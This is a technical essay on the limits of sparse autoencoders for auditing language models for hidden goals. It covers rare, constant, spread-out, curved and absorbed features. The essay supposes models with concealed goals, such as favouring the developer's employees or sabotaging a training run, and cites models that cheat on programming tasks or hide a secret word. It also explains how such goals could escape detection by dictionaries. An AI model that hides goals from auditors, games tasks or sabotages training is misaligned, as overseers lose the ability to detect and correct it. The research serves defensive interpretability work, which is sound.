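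In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries until their reconstructions stopped improving. The number of tokens this took grew more slowly than the dictionary, roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of latents. They point out that this trend must break down eventually, because the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero. They trained their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens.

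A reconstruction score may also stop improving long before the latents settle. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with references trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was usually close to the reference by 25 million tokens. But when they paired up the latents of two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, few pairs pointed in nearly the same direction:

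| Training tokens | Close matches, BatchTopK | Close matches, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

A close match meant a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. Ghosh and colleagues did not break the matches down by frequency. Also, a reference dictionary isn't a list of the model's true features.

Latents for rare features can also be mistaken for dead ones. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. A latent that perfectly matched a feature occurring 6 times per billion tokens would go that long without firing about 94% of the time. Their training method uses dead latents to model leftover reconstruction error, which might pull such a latent away from the feature it had begun to match.

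### Named concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic measured how a concept's frequency in the training text affects whether a dictionary has a latent for it. They used three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). Chemical elements that came up often almost always had a latent, while those that came up rarely did not. Larger dictionaries included rarer concepts.

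A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so that frequency was a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in that dictionary.

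By the same rule, a dictionary with 65,536 live latents would include concepts that occur at least about 15,000 times per billion tokens. The worked example put this threshold at 6, so it greatly overstated what a small dictionary can include. It also assumed about one active feature for every four tokens, which is unrealistically few. A run of 500 million tokens would contain thousands of examples of a concept at the 15,000 threshold, so width would be the tighter limit. With 12 million live latents, the same run would contain only about 40 examples of a concept at that dictionary's threshold, and the amount of data would matter much more.

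The researchers trained the SAEs on a mixture of text very similar to Claude's own training text, so they couldn't tell whether an element's frequency mattered in the SAEs' training text or in Claude's. Claude itself may represent rare elements more weakly. The information can also be present without a dedicated latent. The researchers note that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

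### When common features take many latents

So far each feature has needed only one latent. But the values of some features lie along a curve or surface, and an SAE may keep lowering its loss on such a feature by adding latents that each cover a smaller piece of it. Michaud and colleagues model the loss with $n$ latents as $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is small, each extra latent lowers the loss only a little, but the loss keeps falling as many more are added.

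In the best allocation, one more latent must bring the same gain wherever it goes. That gain is $\beta\, p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, so

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is less than $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is less than 1, and the number of features that get at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary. If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is greater than 1, and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ over all features is finite. The most common features then keep a fixed share of the latents no matter how large the dictionary gets. The last feature included is the one whose allocation has fallen to a single latent, so the number of features discovered is

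$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$ the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large discovers only about five times as many features.

A single curved feature can be enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with $\alpha = 0.5$ in which only the most common feature was curved and the others needed one latent each. A dictionary of 100 million latents discovered just 3 million features, so about 97% of the latents went to the curved one. A $\beta$ of 0.05, for instance, would produce this split. Relative to the frequency of the most common feature, the 97-millionth latent on the curve lowers the loss by about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, and the frequency of the feature at rank 3 million is also about $2 \times 10^{-10}$. Discovering rarer features would require a larger dictionary.

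Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave this way, because nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a real model. When they trained SAEs on points from hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, low enough to be a problem. But when the points could also vary in their distance from the centre, as a feature of varying strength would, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They call this probably the strongest argument against the bad case.

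Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less convincing. They ranked the latents of two Gemma dictionaries by how often they fire, found that frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, and took these to suggest an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $1+\alpha$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative and put the dictionaries outside the bad case. How often latents fire may also be a poor guide to how often features occur.

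If many latents cover one small curve, their directions should be nearly parallel. Michaud and colleagues found few latents with such close neighbours in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They found more in a vision model, but those could just be duplicates.

Other measurements don't settle the question. The loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ in the good case and $N^{-\beta}$ in the bad one, so a smooth loss curve like Gemma's fits either case. The frequency threshold falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in the good case and $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ in the bad one, so the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, roughly $1/N$, fits either case if that case's exponent, $\alpha$ or $\beta$, is small.

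### Tests where the true features are known

The allocation model describes the best dictionary of a given size, but training may not find it. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with a second version of their artificial data, in which the frequencies of the 3,200 features ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred. Each SAE again had at least one latent per feature. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

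A high score is possible with so few features because the most common 9% of features in this distribution account for about 59% of all feature activations. A dictionary containing only those could still reconstruct much of a typical activation. Every SAE had enough latents for all the features, so training failed to find the missing ones, and a wider dictionary might not fix that.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a starker mismatch. In 200 training runs on artificial data with nested features, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered all the features. The typical feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest latent, and the SAEs activated about ten times as many latents as there were active features. The runs covered only 10 of 165 planned settings, so results may differ in the others.

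Lack of data can't explain every such failure. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a benchmark with 16,384 known features, some of which tend to occur together or only when a more general feature is active. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples. The rarest features occurred in about 1 in 2,000 samples, so each appeared roughly 100,000 times. Even so, the latents of the best SAE design detected their best-matching features with an average F1 score of 0.88. F1 accounts for both false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1. Probes, which had the advantage of labelled examples, reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately made the dictionaries too small because they expect real models to have more features than any dictionary has latents. When features outnumber latents, the training loss encourages latents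 that mix several features.

Sparsity can also help recovery. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that SAEs generally fail to recover all features unless those features are extremely sparse. When few features are active at once, each is easier to separate from the others. A rare goal might therefore be easier to recover if few other features are active alongside it, but it still has to appear in the training data often enough for the SAE to learn it.

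Artificial vectors don't capture what a trained network does with its features. Board games are a useful compromise because a model trained on lists of moves has to keep track of the board, and researchers can calculate the true position at every move. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained over 500 SAEs on a chess model and over 500 on an Othello model. For each property such as "there is a white knight on f3", they took the F1 score of the latent that detected it best. They averaged these scores over all such properties, 768 in chess, to get a coverage score. They also tried to reconstruct the whole board using all the latents that reliably indicated a particular piece on a particular square.

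| | Chess: single latents | Chess: whole board | Othello: single latents | Othello: whole board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| SAE, random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes show that the models represented nearly all of this information. The dictionaries kept most of it, but often spread a single property across several latents. For example, each latent might fire on one common arrangement of pieces that includes the knight, and several such latents together would show where the knight is. Someone who knows the rules of chess can combine them, but an auditor searching the labels for a goal nobody has described would have a much harder time. These are early SAEs on small models, and Karvonen and colleagues did not report whether rarer positions were harder to recover.

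### Good labels on random directions

Auditors have no list of a language model's true features to check latents against, so they often judge latents by whether they make sense. Korznikov and colleagues examined how much this shows. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B while keeping each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. With 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the chance that these directions could match an arbitrary feature was less than $10^{-315}$.

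The restricted BatchTopK dictionary nevertheless did almost as well as the ordinary one. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary dictionary, and its latents scored 0.88 rather than 0.90 on an automated test of their labels. In a probing test, its best single latent identified properties such as a text's language or topic with 66% accuracy, compared with 72%. On a test of edits, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing what language Parisians speak, the restricted dictionary scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72.

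Ordinarily trained SAEs did better overall than the random controls. Across the models, layers and types of control, they explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and they did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. In a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

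*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on language models with random weights got label and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models. In the board-game study, SAEs trained on models with random weights scored far lower, because the researchers checked latents against known facts about the board. An auditor can't assume from readable labels that the dictionary has found the model's features, let alone the rare ones.

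The experiments also suggest why dictionaries might miss rare features. After 5% of training, one ordinary dictionary explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its latents had barely turned from their random starting directions. If small adjustments remove most of the loss, training may put little pressure on a latent to turn all the way towards a rare feature. Korznikov and colleagues did not test this directly.

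### Goals that rarely act

Suppose a model favours its developer's employees, but only when a user claims to be one. One conversation in 100,000 includes such a claim, each conversation is 1,000 tokens long, and the relevant feature is active on 20 tokens of each conversation with the claim. The feature is then active on 200 tokens per billion, or about 100 tokens in a training set of 500 million drawn from the full mix of conversations. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary would need around 5 million live latents for an even chance of including the feature. The rule comes from single-word concepts such as cities, so it's only a rough guide for a goal.

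If the dictionary has no such latent, an auditor who posed as an employee would make the feature active but see nothing on the list that matched it. Training the dictionary on more such conversations could help by making the feature more common in its data. The auditor might also see latents for parts of the goal, such as the developer's name and flattery, since each part may be common enough to have its own latent. Someone would still have to work out how the parts fit together.

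Rarity should be less of a problem for a goal that shapes much of what a model does. Suppose an agent's goal is active only when the agent chooses its next step, at one token in every 10,000. That is 100,000 occurrences per billion tokens, over a thousand times the threshold for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. A goal that influenced most of the agent's choices could hardly be rarer than that in the agent's transcripts. OpenAI's toxic persona latent fits this argument, since morally dubious characters are common in ordinary text and the dictionary had a latent for them before any fine-tuning.

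This argument only works if the dictionary's training text includes situations where the goal affects the model's behavior. A goal that guides every decision an agent makes may still be rare in web text. The argument also doesn't cover goals that rarely affect behavior but cause great harm, such as sabotaging a training run when the model has access to one.

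## Goals that are always on, spread out or curved

An SAE could miss a goal that shaped everything a model did, even though it would have plenty of examples to learn from. SAEs are good at finding features that are active only some of the time and lie along a single direction. A goal may always be active, show up only as small changes in many latents, or vary in a way that needs more than one direction to describe.

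### Directions present on every token

An SAE's decoder adds a fixed vector, the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, to every reconstruction, regardless of which latents are active. The encoder has its own bias, $b_{\text{enc}}$.

Suppose a model's goal adds the same vector $g$ to the activation on every token. Any SAE that works on the activations without $g$ will work equally well on the activations with it after two adjustments:

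$$b_{\text{dec}} \to b_{\text{dec}} + g, \qquad b_{\text{enc}} \to b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}\,g$$

The new encoder bias cancels the effect of $g$ on the latents, so each latent keeps its value. The new decoder bias adds $g$ back into the reconstruction, so the residual stays the same too. The sparsity penalty depends only on the latents, so the loss doesn't change. A model with the goal and a model without it could therefore have the same active latents on every prompt.

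If $g$ has length $s$ and is perpendicular to everything else, giving it its own latent adds at least $\lambda s - \lambda^2/4$ to the loss on every token, while representing it with the bias adds nothing. In a TopK SAE, the latent would use up one of the $k$ places on every token.

A goal that is almost always active can produce a misleading latent. If the goal is active on 90% of tokens, the SAE can put it in the bias and cancel it on the other 10% with a latent pointing the opposite way. The sparsity penalty for this latent is roughly a ninth of the penalty for one that fires whenever the goal is active. The auditor would see a latent whose examples all come from situations where the model *isn't* pursuing the goal.

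Real activations can have very large constant parts. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, trained SAEs on π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. On their physical robot, the activations shared a constant offset that made up 88 to 95% of their length. No sparsity weight gave a dictionary with close to the 50 active latents they wanted while the offset was left in. They therefore subtracted the average activation before training, and the dictionaries for the main part of the model then left about 2% of the variance unexplained.

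That score doesn't cover the offset, because variance measures differences from the average. The latents that Ahmed and colleagues could name related to things that change during an attempt, such as the hand closing or the arm moving down. They used a separate fine-tuned model and dictionary for each of two tasks, stacking cups and putting a pot and its lid on a stove. If the stove model represents "put the lid on the pot" the same way at every step, that representation was part of the average they subtracted. Nobody has shown that the offset contains such a representation, and most of the offset may be unrelated to the task.

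Subtracting the mean activation is common, and for good reason. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces many dead latents to constant offsets, which training doesn't correct in time. For the protein model AlphaFold3, subtracting the mean reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%. But the SAE then learns how activations vary around the mean, not what they all share, as *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) also subtracts the mean from a robot model's activations.

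Other standard tools also have trouble with constant features. The recovery score that Shi and colleagues use in their survey divides by a feature's variance, so it is undefined for a feature that never varies. Training a probe for a goal requires examples where the goal is absent, and there are none if the model always has it.

An auditor can't isolate the goal by reading the bias alone, because the bias is a single vector that sums everything constant, including what the model needs for ordinary grammar and formatting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. Constant features occur together on every token, so the auditor needs activations from a model that lacks the goal to separate it from the rest.

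### Average differences between two models

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, made this comparison without a dictionary. They ran the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in its middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

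$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}\left[h^{\text{ft}}_j - h^{\text{base}}_j\right]$$

Here $j$ is the position in the text. Averaging removes most of what depends on the particular passage, and subtracting removes the offset that the two models share. This leaves the kind of constant change that an SAE trained on the fine-tuned model could put in its bias.

They interpreted the difference in two main ways. They inserted it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and recorded which words the model predicted. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. For this model, the predicted words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the difference to its activations and requested a joke about a barista and a physicist, the output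 mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 models with known fine-tuning. Some had learned false facts, some gave bad advice, and others were hiding a secret word in a guessing game. An AI agent tried to work out what each model had been trained for, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. An answer usually had to identify the general subject to get a 2, and higher grades required details.

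| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The web text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, so the auditor didn't have to guess which prompts would trigger the behaviour. This is an advantage over reading latents on a chosen set of prompts. But the method often identifies a subject more clearly than a goal. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments", which would also fit a model trained on good financial advice.

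The method also requires an earlier version of the model, though apparently it doesn't have to be the one from just before the change. In a test on ten models with false facts, the agent did about as well when it compared the fine-tuned chat model with the base model, from before any chat training.

A more serious limit is that narrow training exaggerates the trace. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two. This pattern is expected if the constant trace came from overfitting.

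Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data also removed most of the trace. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agents no longer averaged above a grade of 2. Mixing the data also made one Llama model learn the false facts less well, but this effect was much smaller in the other two models. A model can therefore learn what it was trained on without an easily readable constant trace, and the same may well be true of a goal acquired during broad training.

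*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) warns that putting the average difference directly through an SAE to label it can mislead. Latents can't be negative, so they can't directly represent something that fine-tuning reduced. It is safer to run the SAE on each model's full activations and then compare each latent's average between the models.

### Goals spread over several latents

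Even with two models to compare, a change may be hard to notice if it affects many latents slightly. Suppose a goal shifts the activation by a vector of length 1, and the dictionary represents this shift using $n$ perpendicular latents in equal parts. Each latent then rises by $1/\sqrt n$. With 100 latents, each rises by 0.1 and accounts for 1% of the shift's squared length. An auditor who ranks latents by how much they changed may find latents unrelated to the goal at the top.

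*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives a milder example. It tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 factual questions. The model answered 235 correctly, refused 147, and confabulated on 402, meaning that it gave a wrong answer with apparent confidence. A probe on the activation just before the answer's first word distinguished upcoming refusals from confabulations with accuracy 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the best classifier that saw only the question.

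Kazei then looked for this refusal direction in a dictionary of 32,768 latents. No single latent matched it, but it was related to a group of latents for ways of speaking, including hedging about the present moment, deferential official language, polite phrasing, first-person speech and apology. Another latent related to the word "As", because nearly all the refusals began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". An auditor reading this list might conclude that the model was being polite, but would still have to infer that it was about to refuse.

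The refusal itself may be less spread out than the list suggests. Steering with the "As" latent alone made the model begin with a refusal phrase on all 30 questions Kazei tried, even though the latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 to 0.25 with the probe's directions. The apology latent fired on 97% of refusals, but steering with it never produced an apology. So most of the group correlated with refusals, but there is no evidence that they caused them. Even the "As" latent didn't control the whole refusal, since only about a third of the answers that began this way ended as refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words had about the same effect.

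Kazei found no latent for confabulation. The latents that were more active before wrong answers concerned the topic, the phrasing of the question and the format of an answer. This could be a gap in the dictionary, which had been trained on the base version of the model and explained only half the variance of these activations. But Kazei's probe for correctness, which doesn't depend on the dictionary, beat the best guess from the question alone by at most 3 points, which is within the noise. In this model, confabulation may simply be what the usual answering process produces when the fact is missing, in which case it would be a tendency with no representation of its own.

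This doesn't hold for every model. In Llama 3.2 3B, similar probes on two other sets of questions beat the guess based on the question by 21 to 25 points, so that model represents something about whether its answer will be right. Kazei used a dictionary to decompose activations only for Qwen, so it is unclear whether a dictionary for Llama would have a latent for this information.

### Latents that fire on much of the text

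Some signals are not always on but are still present on a large share of tokens, and dictionaries do represent some of them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied "dense" latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers had suspected that these latents were side effects of training the SAE. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the dense latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense signals evidently come from the model.

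Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. This makes sense for a signal that is always present but varies in strength. A latent's activation can't go below zero, so an SAE can put the average strength in the bias and use one latent for values above it and another for values below it.

Sun and colleagues found dense latents that represent a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, how uncertain the model's next-word prediction is, whether a word carries much meaning, and the first letter of the next word. They explained less than half of the dense latents they found. Some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Others may contain the right information but blended, because two latents that are nearly always active together can reconstruct two signals even if each latent represents a mix of both.

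The latents most relevant to an auditor are those Sun and colleagues call context-binding latents, whose meaning seems to change from one text to another. In one passage, a pair of these latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. To test this, Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs and asked another model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. The answer was unclear at most 5% of the time when the examples came from the same passage, but 53 to 80% of the time when they came from other passages.

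They present this as suggestive, because the latents could also represent an abstract property that people find hard to name. But if a model tracked its current aim in the same way, the latent would have no fixed label. Someone who collected the web text that activated it most strongly would see a jumble of topics, and would have to study the latent within a single conversation to learn what it was tracking.

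The dictionary doesn't capture all dense structure either, since some of it probably ends up in the dense part of the residual.

### Features on circles and surfaces

Features that lie along a curve or surface need more than one number to describe. A model could represent the days of the week as points on a circle, for example, so that Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday. Michaud and colleagues allow for this by writing the activation as

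$$h = \sum_i S_i f_i$$

where $f_i$ is now a short vector, and the matrix $S_i$ places it in the part of the activation space that belongs to feature $i$. For a circle, $f_i = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$.

A latent can only add positive multiples of one direction, so a circle needs several. Four are enough for a perfect reconstruction if they point right, left, up and down. At an angle $\theta$, their values add up to $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, which averages $4/\pi \approx 1.27$ around the circle. With more directions, each point can use just the two nearest ones. For $n$ evenly spaced directions, the average becomes

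$$\frac{n}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$$

or about 1.05 for 8 directions and 1.01 for 24. The reconstruction was already perfect with four, but the sparsity penalty still rewards adding more.

Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with 4, 8 or 24 latents on points from a circle. Each latent fired on its own arc, a pattern they call tiling, and the loss kept falling until the SAE had dozens of latents. Tiling may affect how many rarer features a dictionary finds, and it also hides how the arcs relate to each other.

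This matters little for days of the week, because the latents for Monday and Tuesday are readable and everyone knows their order. But suppose a model balances a user's wishes against its developer's, and represents the balance as a position on a curve. Each latent would cover part of the range, and its label would describe the conversations that usually fall there, such as customer complaints or requests to break a rule. The list of latents would not show that they form a single scale. This is only a possibility, because the experiments on tiling used artificial data and did not involve goals.

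Tiling also depends on the SAE's design and the feature's shape. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* explains that a ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. On a circle of fixed size, such a boundary cuts off one arc. If the distance from the centre varies, the same boundary cuts off a wide arc of a large circle and misses a small circle entirely, so the latent no longer corresponds to a fixed range of angles. This may be why Michaud and colleagues saw little tiling when they let the distance vary. TopK SAEs instead assume that each concept occupies its own range of angles, which doesn't depend on distance in the same way, so they may be more prone to tiling.

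### Why a few latents were enough at OpenAI

The best evidence against all these worries is the toxic persona latent that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o. Among the models they compared, the increase in this latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and a single prompt could be enough to do so. One latent was sufficient even though being malicious across many subjects is a broad disposition, which one might expect to be always on or spread out.

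The latent's activity also rose before misaligned answers appeared. When the team mixed correct and incorrect training data, it rose substantially at 5% incorrect data, while the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which also scored 0% on the test.

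Even here, the disposition was partly spread across several latents. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, whereas steering with a satire latent made it produce false statements. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and no single latent's effect matched any of these mixtures. Models trained on obviously bad advice activated latents for sarcasm, and those trained on subtly bad advice activated one for understatement. Still, a handful of latents was enough to suggest the right hypothesis.

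It worked partly because the team trained the SAE on the base model and then froze it. If fine-tuning adds a constant vector $\Delta$ to every activation, the input to latent $i$ rises by $w_i \cdot \Delta$ on every token, where $w_i$ is that latent's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. The frozen biases can't adjust to cancel this, so a change that is always on can still raise the average activation of the latents it aligns with. An SAE trained from scratch on the misaligned model could have absorbed the same change into its bias.

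The dictionary also already had a suitable latent, because such characters appear in some ordinary texts and not others. If a goal first forms during later training, a dictionary from the base model may have no latent for it.

The fine-tuning was also short and narrow. Wang and colleagues point out that the model's representations should have stayed much the same, and that the misaligned persona was likely to be among the largest changes. Minder and colleagues' finding that narrow training leaves unusually strong traces supports this. After longer and more varied training, many other things would have changed too, and Wang and colleagues suggest that an auditor might then need tools designed to compare two models directly.

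The toxic persona latent was also not very active in some models whose answers looked misaligned. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, including harmless ones, it began to give some slightly incoherent answers that the grader counted as misaligned. For example, when a user asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, the suggestions included urinating on it every morning to assert dominance. Wang and colleagues think these answers probably had a different cause.

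## Splitting and absorption: latents that hide a general goal behind specific ones

A dictionary can have a latent for a general goal that doesn't activate in the situations an auditor examines. SAE training favors using few latents per token, and one specific latent can often encode what would otherwise take both a specific latent and a general one. When that happens, the auditor sees only the specific latent.

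In *splitting*, several narrower latents divide one feature among them. A small dictionary might have one latent for mathematics, while a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. In *absorption*, the general latent still fires on most of the examples its label suggests, but not on some tokens where a more specific latent carries its direction instead.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named absorption in *A is for Absorption* and consider it a worse problem than splitting. They found an example of splitting in one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, which had one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Anyone who reads both labels can see that these latents belong together, whereas absorption leaves gaps in what a latent detects that can't be seen from any label.

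### Why sparsity rewards specific latents

Chanin and colleagues use two features to show how absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. Let $w_1$ be the direction of a general feature, such as "starts with S", and $w_2$ the direction of a specific one, such as "the word *short*". The directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The specific feature never occurs without the general one, so the activation is $w_1 + w_2$ with probability $p_{11}$, $w_1$ with probability $p_{10}$, and zero otherwise.

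The SAE has two latents. Their encoder directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ determine when they fire, and their decoder directions $D_1$ and $D_2$ determine what they add to the reconstruction:

$$u_1 = w_1 - \delta w_2, \quad u_2 = w_2, \quad D_1 = w_1, \quad D_2 = w_2 + \delta w_1$$

The number $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the degree of absorption. When only the general feature is present, the latents have values 1 and 0 and rebuild $w_1$ exactly. When both features are present, the values are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

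$$(1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2$$

So the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. The average sum of the latents' values, which the sparsity penalty multiplies by $\lambda$, is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

Suppose the general feature is present on 25% of tokens and the specific one on 5%, so that $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. The sum falls from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption, where the general latent does not fire whenever the specific feature is present.

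Shi and colleagues note that this compares only one family of dictionaries, so it doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs. The family also lets $D_2$ grow longer than 1. SAEs with this penalty usually keep every decoder direction at length 1, because training could otherwise shrink the latents' values and lengthen the directions to compensate. With that rule, the specific latent needs a value of $\sqrt 2$ at full absorption, and the sum falls only to about 0.27.

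That is still the lowest possible sum for a perfect reconstruction in this example. Without a decoder bias, the values of latents with unit-length directions can't add up to less than the length of the vector they rebuild. The vector $w_1 + w_2$ has length $\sqrt 2$, which equals the sum under full absorption. But the example assumes a strict hierarchy, fixed strengths and no other features, and it doesn't show that training would find the absorbing solution.

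Chanin and colleagues therefore trained SAEs with four latents on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. When one feature occurred only with another, at the same frequencies as in the example above, the SAE learned full absorption for that pair but still recovered the other two features.

Absorption became partial when the general feature varied in strength:

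| General feature | Specific feature | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | absent | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The general latent now fires weakly to correct the strength, and stops firing when the general feature is weaker than usual. Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on tokens with both. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no penalty on the latents' values, also showed absorption, because using fewer latents on one token leaves more for others.

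The same incentive can lead to splitting. If at least one specific feature is present whenever the general one is, and each specific feature has a latent that absorbs the general one, a separate latent for the general feature never has to fire, so the dictionary doesn't need it.

Splitting can also happen when there are no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Makelov and colleagues used data from two clusters of random points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two latents for every penalty weight up to about 7. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found that a two-valued property concerning the position of names in a sentence was spread over at least ten latents. Each fired on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. An auditor who read the labels of these latents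 would be unlikely to work out what they had in common.

### A letter latent that skips a word

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real dictionaries by studying first letters, because the correct answer is known for every token. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then a new word, and examined the activation at the new word. Linear probes trained on these activations showed which letters the model represented.

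One dictionary for layer 3 had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could name it. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead.

The direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers set the "short" latent to zero, the model's score for S, relative to its average score for the other letters, fell by more than 6. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when they repeated the test after removing the probe's direction from the "short" latent. The latent that people would label "short" was therefore also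 giving later layers the information that the word starts with S.

The team found some absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They defined the absorption rate as the share of the probe's correctly classified tokens on which all the letter's own latents were inactive and one other latent clearly took their place. Average rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries.

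These rates are rough because the researchers chose the thresholds by hand and, as Shi and colleagues note, gave no estimate of false positives. The rates may well be too low, since the measure ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents take over together. The measure also stops working at around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved information about the letter to a later token.

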